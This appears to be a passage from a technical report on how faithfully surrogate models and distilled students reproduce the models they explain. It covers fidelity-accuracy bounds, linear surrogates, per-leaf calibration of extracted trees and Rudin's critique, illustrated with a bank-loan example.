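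Higher fidelity also did not always come with higher student accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where the teacher was an ensemble of up to twelve networks, the student's agreement with the teacher kept rising as the ensemble grew, but its accuracy hardly improved beyond four networks. Among the different kinds of training images, blended photographs at a temperature of 4 gave the highest fidelity but not the highest accuracy.

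### Two studies from 2025 that seem to disagree

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained students in pairs, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the true labels of the same images. They found a strong positive correlation between the distilled student's advantage in fidelity over its partner and its advantage in accuracy. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, the distilled student had an accuracy of 60.8% and its partner 35.4%. With all of the data, the accuracies were 76.5% and 74.4%.

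Distillation probably helps most when data is scarce because the teacher's probabilities convey some of what it learned from the full dataset. When Lanzillotta and colleagues gave students only the teacher's predicted class, the benefit shrank, especially with small training sets.

However, some of the correlation arises because a student's accuracy limits its fidelity. The teacher's accuracy was presumably near 74%, since it had learned from labels on the full dataset. A student with an accuracy of 35.4% can agree with such a teacher on at most about 61% of images, while one with 60.8% can agree on up to 86%. A large gain in accuracy therefore allows a large gain in fidelity, whatever caused the gain in accuracy. A student of a different teacher would be a better comparison than a student trained on labels, because it would also learn from a teacher but would not imitate this one.

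In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for language models. Their students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and their teachers up to 14 billion. They ranked the students by performance and by agreement with the teacher, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.63 on six sets of mathematical problems and from −0.32 to 0.21 on eight sets of commonsense questions. Only two of the fourteen were statistically significant, and both were negative.

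The largest, −0.63, is for a set of arithmetic problems called MultiArith. "Performance" here seems to mean the improvement from distillation, as it evidently does where Ramesh and colleagues relate it to the students' size. It can hardly mean the students' final accuracy. The teachers' accuracies on MultiArith were about 93 to 97%, so by the accuracy bounds a student's agreement with its teacher can't differ from its own accuracy by more than about 3 to 7 points. The distilled students' accuracies ranged from 73 to 98%, so the more accurate students must generally have agreed more with their teachers.

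On that reading, size may explain the negative correlation, because the small students had the most room to improve but agreed least with their teachers. The 0.5-billion-parameter student of the largest teacher improved on MultiArith from 76% to between 86 and 91%, depending on the distillation method, and then agreed with the teacher on about 85% of problems. The 7-billion-parameter student hardly improved because it was already at 97%, but accuracy that high means it must have agreed with the teacher on at least 92% of problems.

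The two studies therefore compare different things. Lanzillotta and colleagues relate a gain in fidelity to a gain in accuracy, for networks identical to their teacher. Ramesh and colleagues relate the level of agreement to what seems to be a gain in performance, and pool students of different sizes. Their students had also learned from large amounts of text before distillation, so they could solve many problems without the teacher. The conflict largely disappears when one compares the same small student before and after distillation. On MultiArith, its agreement with the largest teacher rose from 74% to 85%, and its accuracy also increased.

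Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, reports that agreement between student and teacher was roughly the same across four pairs of image networks and unrelated to gains in accuracy. But the only significant gains were about 0.2 points, so there was almost no improvement for fidelity to correlate with.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how many word sequences the student and teacher shared in the reasoning they wrote before their answers. This overlap did not correlate significantly with performance. In one example, the student followed the teacher's steps closely but multiplied 28 by 4 and got 56. In another, it reached the right answer by entirely different steps.

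### What carries over to readable surrogates

The independent-teacher control works for any surrogate. The bank could train its ensemble again with a different random seed, fit a second tree to the new ensemble, and test both trees against the original ensemble. If the first tree agrees with the original on 91% of applicants and the second on 90%, the first tree contains little that is specific to the original ensemble, so it would be a poor tool for finding faults that arose by chance in training. This test requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

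The experiment with the split training set supports fitting surrogates to inputs that the explained model hasn't seen. It also suggests that a surrogate fitted to the model's own training data may look better because it is more accurate, even though it is less faithful. Fitting a tree to the ensemble's probabilities instead of its decisions might also help, since probabilities gave the distilled networks more information, but none of these experiments tested this on trees.

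Surrogate trees don't have the same optimization failure, because growing a tree doesn't involve searching for network weights. With enough leaves, a tree can match the model on every training input, as long as identical inputs always have the same label. The search for splits can still fail when two splits are useful only in combination. But if a small tree has low training fidelity and a larger one doesn't, the small tree's size is probably the problem.

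The result for ensembles may not apply to surrogates that are much smaller than their teachers. Stanton and colleagues' students were as complex as each member of the teacher, whereas a tree of depth three is far simpler than even a single network. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that larger, more accurate teachers often produced worse students, because small students couldn't mimic them. Stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem, which fits the evidence that networks learn simple patterns first.

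*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports a similar limit for networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In the main experiments, distillation reduced the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. But a student with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it. A readable tree has far fewer than 1,000 parameters, although particle physics may need more parameters than loan decisions do.

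Fidelity is also harder to interpret when the explained model chooses its outputs at random, as language models often do. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes running the model again on the same inputs and using its agreement with itself as the reference level for the surrogate. This avoids counting the model's randomness as the surrogate's error, but a surrogate can exceed the reference level. Suppose a model approves an applicant in 80% of runs. Two runs agree 68% of the time, while a surrogate that always approves this applicant agrees with 80% of runs, the most that any surrogate with a fixed answer can achieve.

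## Linear surrogates that match a network but miss its advantage

A linear surrogate can't copy a nonlinear network exactly, however well the analyst fits it, whereas a student network with the same architecture as its teacher can in principle do so. Analysts still use linear surrogates for models that predict numbers, because each feature has a single coefficient that shows which way it moves the prediction.

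In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh asks whether a linear surrogate that closely matches a neural network also keeps the network's accuracy advantage over a simpler model. In his experiments, the surrogate kept none of it. A few lines of algebra show that this had to happen, and how the surrogate's fidelity depends on the network's accuracy.

### Four networks and their surrogates

Eshbaugh's linearity score is the R² between a network and its best linear surrogate, so a score of 1 means that the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The score describes the network rather than the data, since a network can learn a nearly linear function from data with a curved pattern.

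In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted three models to each of four datasets: a linear baseline trained on the true values, a neural network, and a linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs. One dataset is synthetic, with a single input $x$ between −4 and 4 and a target of $x\sin x$ plus noise. The other three cover medical insurance costs, concrete strength, and California house values from the 1990 census. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers of 16 to 128 units.

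| Dataset | Baseline, R² on true values | Network, R² on true values | Surrogate, R² on true values | Surrogate's fidelity to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.008 | 0.975 | −0.014 | −0.011 |
| Insurance costs | 0.784 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.922 |
| Concrete | 0.594 | 0.861 | 0.584 | 0.657 |
| California housing | 0.576 | 0.790 | 0.563 | 0.695 |

The figures for the networks and surrogates are averages over five runs. On insurance costs, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, yet it predicts the costs no better than the baseline. Eshbaugh concludes that the parts of a network's behaviour that a linear formula cannot capture are often critical to accurate prediction, even though they account for less of the variance.

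"Critical" is too strong for insurance, where the surrogate keeps 90% of the network's R². The surrogate loses the network's lead over the baseline, but no linear surrogate could have kept it. The baseline is already the linear formula that best fits the true costs in the training data, so a linear formula fitted to anything else can beat it on new data only by luck. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that some surrogates did slightly worse than the baseline, by at most about 0.012 in the table.

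### How fidelity depends on the network's R²

Let $y$ be the true value, $f$ the network's output, $g$ the surrogate's output and $e=y-f$ the network's error. Suppose $e$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with both the inputs and the network's output. An ideal network, which outputs the average true value for each combination of inputs, meets these conditions exactly.

The true value $y$ is the network's output $f$ plus the error. With unlimited data, an error that is uncorrelated with the inputs does not affect the coefficients of a linear fit, so the surrogate, which is fitted to $f$, and the baseline, which is fitted to $y$, are the same formula.

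Because $e$ is also uncorrelated with $f$, the variance of $y$ is the variance of $f$ plus the variance of $e$. The network's R² is then $\mathrm{Var}(f)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. A least-squares formula explains exactly as much variance as its own predictions have, so the linear R² on the true values is $\mathrm{Var}(g)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$ and the fidelity is $\mathrm{Var}(g)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. Dividing one R² by the other gives

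$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{R^2_{\text{linear}}}{R^2_{\text{network}}}$$

Suppose the best linear formula for the bank's loan losses has an R² of 0.50. The surrogate's fidelity is 0.91 if a network reaches 0.55, and falls to 0.63 if further training takes the network to 0.80. The surrogate is the same formula both times and predicts losses equally well. Its fidelity falls only because the network has learned more that a linear formula can't express. The two R² values determine fidelity here, whereas in classification the two accuracies set only a range for it.

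Eshbaugh doesn't derive this relation, but his figures allow a test of it. It predicts fidelities of 0.90 for insurance, 0.69 for concrete and 0.73 for California from the R² of the baseline and the network, and the actual values are 0.92, 0.66 and 0.70. It also predicts that the surrogate and the baseline will have the same R² on the true values, and they do to within about 0.01 on every dataset.

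For concrete and California, the small misses suggest that the networks' outputs vary about 5% more than the relation allows. Slight overfitting could cause the extra variation, and so could chance differences between the data used for fitting and for scoring.

Comparing the three real tasks would hide the relation. Insurance has both the most accurate network and the highest fidelity, because a linear formula works well for insurance costs. The fall from 0.91 to 0.63 appears only when the task, and therefore the linear R², stays the same.

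The synthetic task shows that a network can have a low linearity score even when the curve it learns is simple. The curve $x\sin x$ is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat, and fidelity is close to zero however well the network does. (The scores are slightly negative because a line fitted to one sample can predict another sample worse than that sample's average does.) A decision tree with seven leaves, however, can fit the curve with an R² of about 0.90 if the inputs are evenly spread.

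### A figure that doesn't fit

One number in Eshbaugh's text is inconsistent with the relation. In his table, the insurance surrogate has an R² of 0.7835 on the true costs in a single run. In his discussion of the same result, he gives 0.6659 and treats the gap between that and the surrogate's high fidelity as a key insight.

If 0.6659 were right, a linear function of the inputs would have to account for about 89% of the network's squared error. Adding a linear correction to the network would then raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe of a trained network. Otherwise, the figure could arise only if the surrogate were fitted or scored differently from the baseline. A copying error is much more likely, because the same table also gives 0.6659 as the fidelity for concrete. Over five runs, the insurance surrogate's R² averaged 0.7832 with a standard deviation of 0.0003.

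So the insurance result supports a narrower claim than the text makes. Imitating a better model made the surrogate neither more nor less accurate than a linear formula trained on the costs themselves.

### False patterns and looser limits

The relation assumes that the network's errors are unrelated to its output. A network that has learned false patterns breaks this assumption, because those patterns are part of both its output and its error.

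In the bank's task, the linear R² is 0.50 and a good network reaches 0.80. Suppose another network has learned everything the good one has, plus false wiggles whose variance is 20% of the variance of the true losses. Its R² is 0.60. The relation predicts a surrogate fidelity of 0.83, but the actual fidelity is 0.50 because the surrogate misses both the real curves and the false wiggles. If more training data removed the wiggles, the network's R² would rise to 0.80 and fidelity to 0.63, just as accuracy and fidelity both improved when the threshold model lost its wrong bands.

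An analyst who knows nothing about the pattern of the network's errors can only set wide limits. Let $D$ be the root mean squared difference between the outputs of surrogate and network, and let RMSE be the root mean squared error of either model on the true values. Then

$$\left|\text{RMSE}_f-D\right|\ \le\ \text{RMSE}_g\ \le\ \text{RMSE}_f+D$$

For insurance, the network's RMSE is about 0.36 standard deviations of the true costs and $D$ is roughly 0.26, so the surrogate's RMSE could be anything from about 0.11 to 0.62, which corresponds to an R² from 0.99 down to 0.61. If a classifier had an accuracy of 0.87 and its surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92, the surrogate would be right at least 79% of the time. The guarantee is weaker for numerical predictions because R² is based on squared errors, and two moderate errors in the same direction add up before squaring.

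### Incomes outside the training range

Fidelity can also stay the same while the network's accuracy drops sharply. For the 2026 workshop presentation of *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh trained a network on California homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested both the network and its linear surrogate on that range and on the two tails. The errors below are RMSEs in units of $100,000.

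| Income range | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the middle range, the network's typical error was about $20,000 smaller than the surrogate's. In the top tenth, the network's error was about $9,000 larger, although fidelity had hardly changed. The network had to extrapolate to incomes absent from its training data, and its error rose by 79%, compared with 17% for the surrogate.

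The reversal means that the assumption behind the relation failed at high incomes. If the network's errors were uncorrelated with its output and with the inputs, the surrogate's mean squared error would equal the network's plus $D^2$, so the surrogate could never be more accurate. In the top tenth of incomes, the network's errors must therefore have been systematic where it departed from the surrogate. For example, its predictions may have curved upwards when house values didn't.

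In the bottom tenth, fidelity was less than half its value in the middle range, yet the surrogate's disadvantage was smaller. The network's outputs may vary much less among poor districts, which would lower R². If the network's errors were still uncorrelated with its output and inputs in the bottom tenth, $D$ would be about 0.40 there and 0.50 in the middle range. The surrogate's predictions would then be closer to the network's in dollars, despite the lower fidelity.

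Suppose the bank starts lending to people who earn more than anyone in its training data. If fidelity stays steady on the new applicants, the surrogate still describes the bank's model about as well as before. But the model could have become much less accurate, and the bank would find out only when some of the new borrowers defaulted.

The shift test covers one dataset, and Eshbaugh doesn't report how much its results varied between runs. The study is a six-page workshop paper by a single author. The algebra doesn't depend on the size of the experiments, but the reversal at high incomes may not recur with other networks or other kinds of shift.

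### More flexible surrogates

A nonlinear surrogate may keep part of the network's advantage. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) explained language models that mark school essays. They trained six models, one for each combination of three writing prompts and two traits, with about 12,700 essays per prompt. The traits were "Expression", which covers how well a pupil puts ideas into words, and "Conventions", which covers things like grammar and punctuation.

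The surrogates received 61 measurable features of each essay, such as average sentence length and variety of vocabulary, rather than its text. Random forests reproduced the models' marks with a held-out R² of 0.81 to 0.95, and did better than three approaches that condensed the features into composites, groups or statistical factors. Hemenway and Wolfe insist on establishing this fidelity before interpreting anything, and they report it separately from the models' agreement with human markers.

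A random forest is too complex to read, so the features were ranked with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that produced it. Features that matched the official marking criteria received 90 to 95% of the importance for Expression but only 12 to 18% for Conventions.

The Conventions models may ignore the criteria and reward something else, but a high R² does not establish this, because the 61 features measure grammar only crudely. The count of grammatical errors, for instance, covers just a few patterns of subject-verb agreement. If pupils who make many mistakes also write simpler sentences, a forest can predict the Conventions mark from sentence structure even when the language model reacts to the mistakes.

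### Matching predictions for different reasons

Even a surrogate with all the right features can match a network's predictions and still misdescribe how the network uses those features. Suppose the bank's network raises its estimate of an applicant's losses by 2 points for each unit of debt if the applicant rents, and by nothing if the applicant owns a home. Half the applicants rent, and debts are spread similarly in both groups. A linear surrogate without an interaction term adds 1 point per unit of debt for every applicant. If income, which affects all applicants in the same linear way, accounts for 80% of the variation in the network's output, the surrogate's fidelity is 0.90, even though it gives the wrong effect of debt for every applicant.

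*Surrogate Fidelity*, a study by researchers at Meta, measured this kind of mismatch between language models. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of closed models such as GPT-4o, so they often study open ones and hope the findings apply to the closed ones too. Nobody trained the open models to imitate the closed ones, so they aren't surrogates in the usual sense, but they raise the same question of whether two models that give the same answers rely on the same evidence.

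The researchers compared eleven models from four families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities for the two answers. They then deleted one sentence at a time and took the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. To score agreement between two models, they computed the squared correlation between their log-odds and, separately, between their attributions. This measure ignores differences in scale.

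Median agreement between pairs of models was 0.72 on predictions and 0.45 on attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences left agreement on predictions at 0.72 but cut agreement on attributions to 0.17. Measurement noise can't explain the sentence-level gap, since repeated measurements of the attributions agreed at 0.91 or better.

Much of the agreement on predictions is agreement that any accurate models would show. Suppose two models have log-odds that average 2 when the true answer is yes and −2 when it is no. Each model's log-odds vary around these averages independently of the other's, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each model is then right 98% of the time, and if both answers are equally common, the squared correlation between their log-odds is 0.64. Yet among questions with the same true answer, their log-odds are unrelated. If the averages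 were 1 and −1, each model would be right 84% of the time and the squared correlation would be 0.25.

The Meta researchers therefore repeated the comparison separately for each correct answer. The medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions on questions whose answer is "true", and 0.41 and 0.43 on the others, so most of the gap disappeared. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, with about 0.2 for predictions and more than 0.5 for attributions. However, keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation.

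Open models agreed closely on which parts of the text their attention layers gave weight to, with a median agreement of 0.90 on BoolQ. But these attention patterns barely predicted which sentences changed another model's answer. Someone who wants to explain a closed model through an open one therefore has to test the attributions directly. This requires only the output probabilities, if the provider releases them.

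Such a test can also show where the explanation is likely to hold. In one case, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B served as a surrogate for GPT-4o to find the sentence in a passage that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for random choice. On the remaining questions, it was right only 47% of the time. Selecting questions on which Qwen was confident of its answer did not improve its accuracy.

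## Fidelity across 25 datasets and within single leaves

Qwen approximated GPT-4o well on a third of the questions and much less well on the rest. A surrogate tree's fidelity can vary just as much, and since every input falls in exactly one leaf, an analyst can measure it leaf by leaf. Johansson and colleagues did this in 2022 for trees extracted from neural networks on 25 datasets. Their results also allow a comparison of fidelity and accuracy on many more tasks than Craven and Shavlik's four.

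All 25 datasets have two classes and are small, with 155 to 2,109 examples. Johansson and colleagues relabelled each network's training examples with the network's predictions and grew an ordinary decision tree from them, without generating new inputs. They did not limit the tree's depth, but they required each leaf to contain at least five training examples. They ran 10-fold cross-validation ten times, so every figure is an average over 100 test sets.

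On average, the networks were right on 80.6% of test examples and the trees on 77.9%, and the two agreed on 88.3%. By the two-class formulas, the trees reproduced about 77% of the networks' errors. These eight datasets cover most of the range:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Baseline agreement | Tree nodes per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| je4243 (software projects) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 91.2% | 53% | 9.0 |
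| Liver disorders | 68.6% | 61.0% | 77.2% | 54% | 15.4 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 71.3% | 71.4% | 98.1% | 59% | 2.1 |
| Blood donation | 74.9% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 62% | 1.9 |
| Sonar | 84.1% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 65% | 14.3 |
| Ionosphere | 91.7% | 87.1% | 85.7% | 81% | 8.2 |
| Breast cancer | 97.1% | 95.4% | 97.1% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 98.1% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 90% | 8.9 |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations from the published averages.

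The first and last rows have the same fidelity, although the network is right 62.6% of the time in the first and 98.1% in the last. In the last row, tic-tac-toe, two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the network and the tree would agree on 90% of boards, so the tree's 91.2% fidelity is little evidence that it imitates the network. With the accuracies in the first row, unrelated models would agree only 53% of the time.

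### Accuracy and tree size as predictors of fidelity

Johansson and colleagues don't report a correlation between network accuracy and fidelity. The rank correlation over the 25 datasets, calculated for this report from their table, is 0.17. It is 0.32 for a second set of networks, which they trained on two thirds of the data. With 25 datasets, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so neither figure is good evidence of a trend.

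A stronger correlation would still be hard to interpret, because two accurate models must agree on most cases, and this alone would produce some of the correlation. With the accuracies in the breast cancer row, for example, fidelity couldn't be below 92.5%.

Class imbalance can make fidelity high even when accuracy is low. In the Haberman data, 225 of 306 patients survived for at least five years after surgery, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 73.5% of the time. The networks were right only 71.3% of the time. They probably predicted survival for nearly everyone, which a tree with a handful of nodes can copy. If so, the networks' low accuracy and the trees' high fidelity both arise because the recorded features are weak predictors of survival.

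Tree size is a much better predictor of fidelity, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between fidelity and the number of nodes per training example. These trees keep splitting until the network gives the same answer for every example in a leaf or the leaf is too small to split, so a network with an intricate pattern of predictions produces a large tree. If there are few examples relative to the number of splits, the tree overfits.

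The result needs testing on other datasets, because this measure was chosen after looking at the figures and the node count alone gives only −0.35. One-sided predictions also produce small trees, so class balance probably explains some of the result. Still, an analyst can calculate the ratio as soon as the tree is finished, without true labels or test data.

### Why a leaf's own figures are too high

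Each leaf's fidelity can be estimated from the training examples already in it, as the share for which the network gives the same answer as the leaf. If the bank's ensemble refused 59 of the 60 training applicants in a "refuse" leaf, the estimate is 98%.

The estimate is usually too high because the program chose the splits to make such shares large. Suppose the ensemble refuses 80% of the applicants in each of four small regions, and the training data contain six applicants from each. The chance that all six in a given region are refusals is 26%, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the four is 70%. A program that favors pure leaves will tend to make that region a leaf and estimate its share of refusals at 100%.

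Across the 25 datasets, these estimates were six percentage points too high on average. For sonar, they implied a fidelity of about 91%, but the trees matched the networks on only 71.5% of test examples. The implied fidelities range from about 90 to 99%, while the actual ones range from 71.5 to 98.1%. Someone who looked only at the leaves would therefore think all 25 trees were good copies.

### Calibrating a leaf

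Johansson and colleagues correct the estimates with Venn-Abers calibration, which uses a held-out calibration set. Vovk and Petej developed the method for probability forecasts in general in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012).

Suppose 40 applicants in the calibration set fall into the "refuse" leaf, and the ensemble refuses 37 of them. For the next applicant who arrives there, the method tries both answers the ensemble might give. If the ensemble approves, it will have refused 37 out of 41, or 90.2%. If it refuses, the count will be 38 out of 41, or 92.7%. The leaf's label changes from "refuse, 98%" to "refuse, 90.2 to 92.7%". In general, with $k$ matches among $l$ calibration cases, the two ends are

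$$p_0=\frac{k}{l+1},\qquad p_1=\frac{k+1}{l+1}$$

Many leaves would have too few calibration cases for this, so Venn-Abers also pools leaves. It ranks them by their original estimates and assumes that a leaf with a higher estimate has at least as high a refusal rate. If the calibration data contradict this order, it merges the leaves concerned. Suppose the next leaf down has an original estimate of 90%, but the ensemble refuses all 20 of its calibration applicants. That rate is higher than the first leaf's 37 out of 40, and it stays higher whether or not the next applicant in either leaf is refused. Venn-Abers therefore merges the two leaves and gives them a shared interval of 93.4 to 95.1%, based on 57 refusals out of 60.

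The width of these Venn-Abers intervals mainly reflects how many calibration cases are behind them. They are not confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 37 refusals out of 40 would be about 80% to 97%.

### Results and cost

After calibration, the estimates were on average 0.7 points too low instead of six points too high. Johansson and colleagues also sorted the estimates into five bins and averaged the gap between estimated and actual fidelity over the bins. Calibration reduced this gap from 6.4 to 1.8 percentage points overall, and from 19.3 to 3.2 for sonar. The gap rose slightly for three datasets (they count two in their text), but fidelity in those was already about 95% or higher, so there was little to correct.

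They report that two other measures of error, log loss and Brier loss, improved on every dataset. But the uncalibrated figures can't be right. Brier loss is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the network's answer, coded as 0 or 1. A tree that matches 98.1% of the answers cannot have a loss above about 0.26, but the table gives 0.951 for Haberman. The program probably used the tree's confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of answer 1. If so, the 0.951 implies that the Haberman networks gave at least 93% of patients the same answer, as their low accuracy already suggested.

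Johansson and colleagues also averaged the intervals over each dataset, and the actual fidelity always fell within the averaged interval. This is a weak test of the individual leaves because, as Vovk and Petej point out, a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always reports the overall frequency is also right on average.

The calibration set took a third of the training data. The networks trained on the rest were slightly but significantly less accurate (79.9% instead of 80.6%). The largest loss was on the liver disorders dataset, where accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.0%. Fidelity hardly changed (88.2% instead of 88.3%), and the trees shrank from an average size of 41.8 to 29.4.

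The bank wouldn't have to set data aside for an ensemble it has already trained, because it can calibrate the tree on last month's applications. The original study had to do so because it worked with fixed datasets.

### A drug-discovery example

Johansson and colleagues also applied the method to a larger task, predicting whether a molecule blocks CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. A drug that blocks it can cause other substances to build up to harmful levels. The dataset contains 12,665 molecules, each described by ten properties that chemists commonly use. The network had five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters.

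The network was right on 76.4% of molecules and the tree on 71.8%. Johansson and colleagues give no overall fidelity for this case, and the accuracies put it anywhere between 48 and 95%. They do give the intervals for three leaves:

| Conditions | Tree's answer | Fidelity interval |
|---|---|---|
| logP at most 1.2 | Does not block the enzyme | 96.1 to 100% |
| logP above 4.1, and four limits on the molecule's structure | Blocks the enzyme | 92.9 to 99.5% |
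| logP above 2.5, and between 47 and 56% of carbon atoms of one type | Undecided | 45.1 to 65.6% |

LogP measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. A chemist can compare the first two rules with what is known about the enzyme and judge whether the network's behavior makes sense. The tree found no simple pattern for the molecules in the third leaf, but Johansson and colleagues stress that the network may still be right about them.

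Conversely, the network is wrong about nearly a quarter of all molecules, and some of those errors may lie in leaves with excellent fidelity. Johansson and colleagues suggest also reporting the network's accuracy for each leaf, which would require true labels for the calibration set. A leaf with high fidelity and low accuracy would interest the bank's risk officers most, because it would describe a fault in the ensemble that they could read and act on.

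### Setting the fidelity in advance

An earlier method lets the analyst choose the fidelity in advance. In *Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (2014), Johansson, König and colleagues combined rule extraction with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of one.

Suppose the bank wants the set to contain the ensemble's decision for 95% of applicants. The analyst runs 99 new applicants through both models. For each one, the analyst finds the share of training examples in the leaf the applicant reaches that had the same decision as the ensemble made for that applicant. If this share is at least 0.30 for 95 of the 99, the tree from then on outputs every decision with a share of at least 0.30. A leaf with 97% refusals outputs "refuse", and a leaf with 60% refusals outputs both decisions.

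All three versions of the method in the 2014 study stayed within the chosen error limit on 27 datasets, with reasonably small prediction sets. But the method doesn't make the tree a better copy of the model, because it meets the target by giving both answers in difficult leaves. Such a prediction is always correct but explains nothing. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration and test sets, so results on a particular test set can fall short.

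*Rule extraction with guarantees from regression models* extends the approach to numerical predictions. Johansson and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that neither of these methods shows the user how faithful each part of the surrogate is. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) provides a similar guarantee for explanations of single images. The user sets a confidence level, and the method selects image features that are enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction at that level.

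### Rudin's objection

Some critics object to surrogates regardless of their measured fidelity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. If people cannot know whether a given explanation is correct, she says, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. She recommends using an interpretable model from the start.

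The first half of the argument needs a qualification, because a surrogate with hundreds of leaves can copy the model exactly and still be unreadable. But for surrogates that people can read, the accuracy bounds support Rudin's argument. A surrogate with a fidelity of 97% is at most three percentage points less accurate than the model it explains, so the bank should ask what it gains from keeping the model.

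On 11 of the 25 datasets, the tree was more accurate than the network or less than one percentage point behind. These include five of the seven datasets with fidelity above 93%. A small difference can still matter. In the breast cancer data, the network misclassified 2.9% of cases and the tree 4.6%, so a hospital could reasonably keep the network.

The second half depends on whether people can find out where the surrogate fails. For an individual applicant, the bank can run both models and see whether they agree. If the ensemble rejects a nurse and the tree approves her, the bank knows that the tree's path does not explain the rejection.

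This check doesn't help someone who reads the tree to learn how the ensemble treats applicants in general, but calibrated leaves do. Suppose 60% of applicants fall into leaves with a fidelity of 98% and the other 40% into leaves with 78%. Overall fidelity is 90%, as in Rudin's example, but 88% of the disagreements are in the second group. The risk officers can rely on the first group of leaves and investigate the second by other means.

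### Limits of the reply

Chance may explain part of the fidelity measured in the highest-scoring leaves. Suppose a tree has 20 leaves, each with a true fidelity of 90% and 40 calibration cases, and the analyst calibrates each leaf separately. The probability that at least one leaf will match the ensemble on 39 or 40 of its cases is about 80%. A leaf with 39 matches gets an interval of 95.1 to 97.6%, well above the true 90%.

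Vovk and Petej's guarantee doesn't prevent this. They prove that one end of the interval is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which in advance. In their proof, it is the upper end if the ensemble's next answer matches the leaf's and the lower end if it doesn't. Pooling leaves reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the same danger for conformal methods, whose guarantees can hold on average but fail for the cases somebody picks out as interesting. Their remedy is to calibrate only on selected cases. The bank could similarly choose its trusted leaves using one month's applications and measure their fidelity on the next month's.

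Rudin's other objection, that a faithful surrogate may use completely different features from the model, is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal record affect the scores and are both correlated with race in the data.

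Calibration would not have settled that dispute, because it measures agreement on predictions, and both accounts of COMPAS could predict the same scores. Comparing how the two models rank the features can help, but *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* notes a lack of methods that use an ensemble's structure to do this. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The name suits a calibrated leaf, because a statement like "The ensemble refuses about nine in ten applicants like these" can be true regardless of how the ensemble reaches its decisions.

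### Leaving some cases unexplained

A surrogate can also leave out the cases it handles badly. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes surrogates made of rules that each cover a box-shaped region of the inputs. An input outside every box has no explanation, which triggers an update of the surrogate.

The bank could also use the tree to make the decisions in its most faithful leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* discusses such hybrid models, which use an interpretable model for some cases and a black box for the rest. In the example with two groups of leaves, the tree would decide on 60% of applicants, and its explanations for them would be exact because they would describe the model making the decisions. Using the tree would change the decision for only 1.2% of all applicants, so accuracy could fall by at most 1.2 percentage points.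 The ensemble, which nobody can read, would still decide on the other 40%, and the tree's explanation would be wrong for more than a fifth of them.
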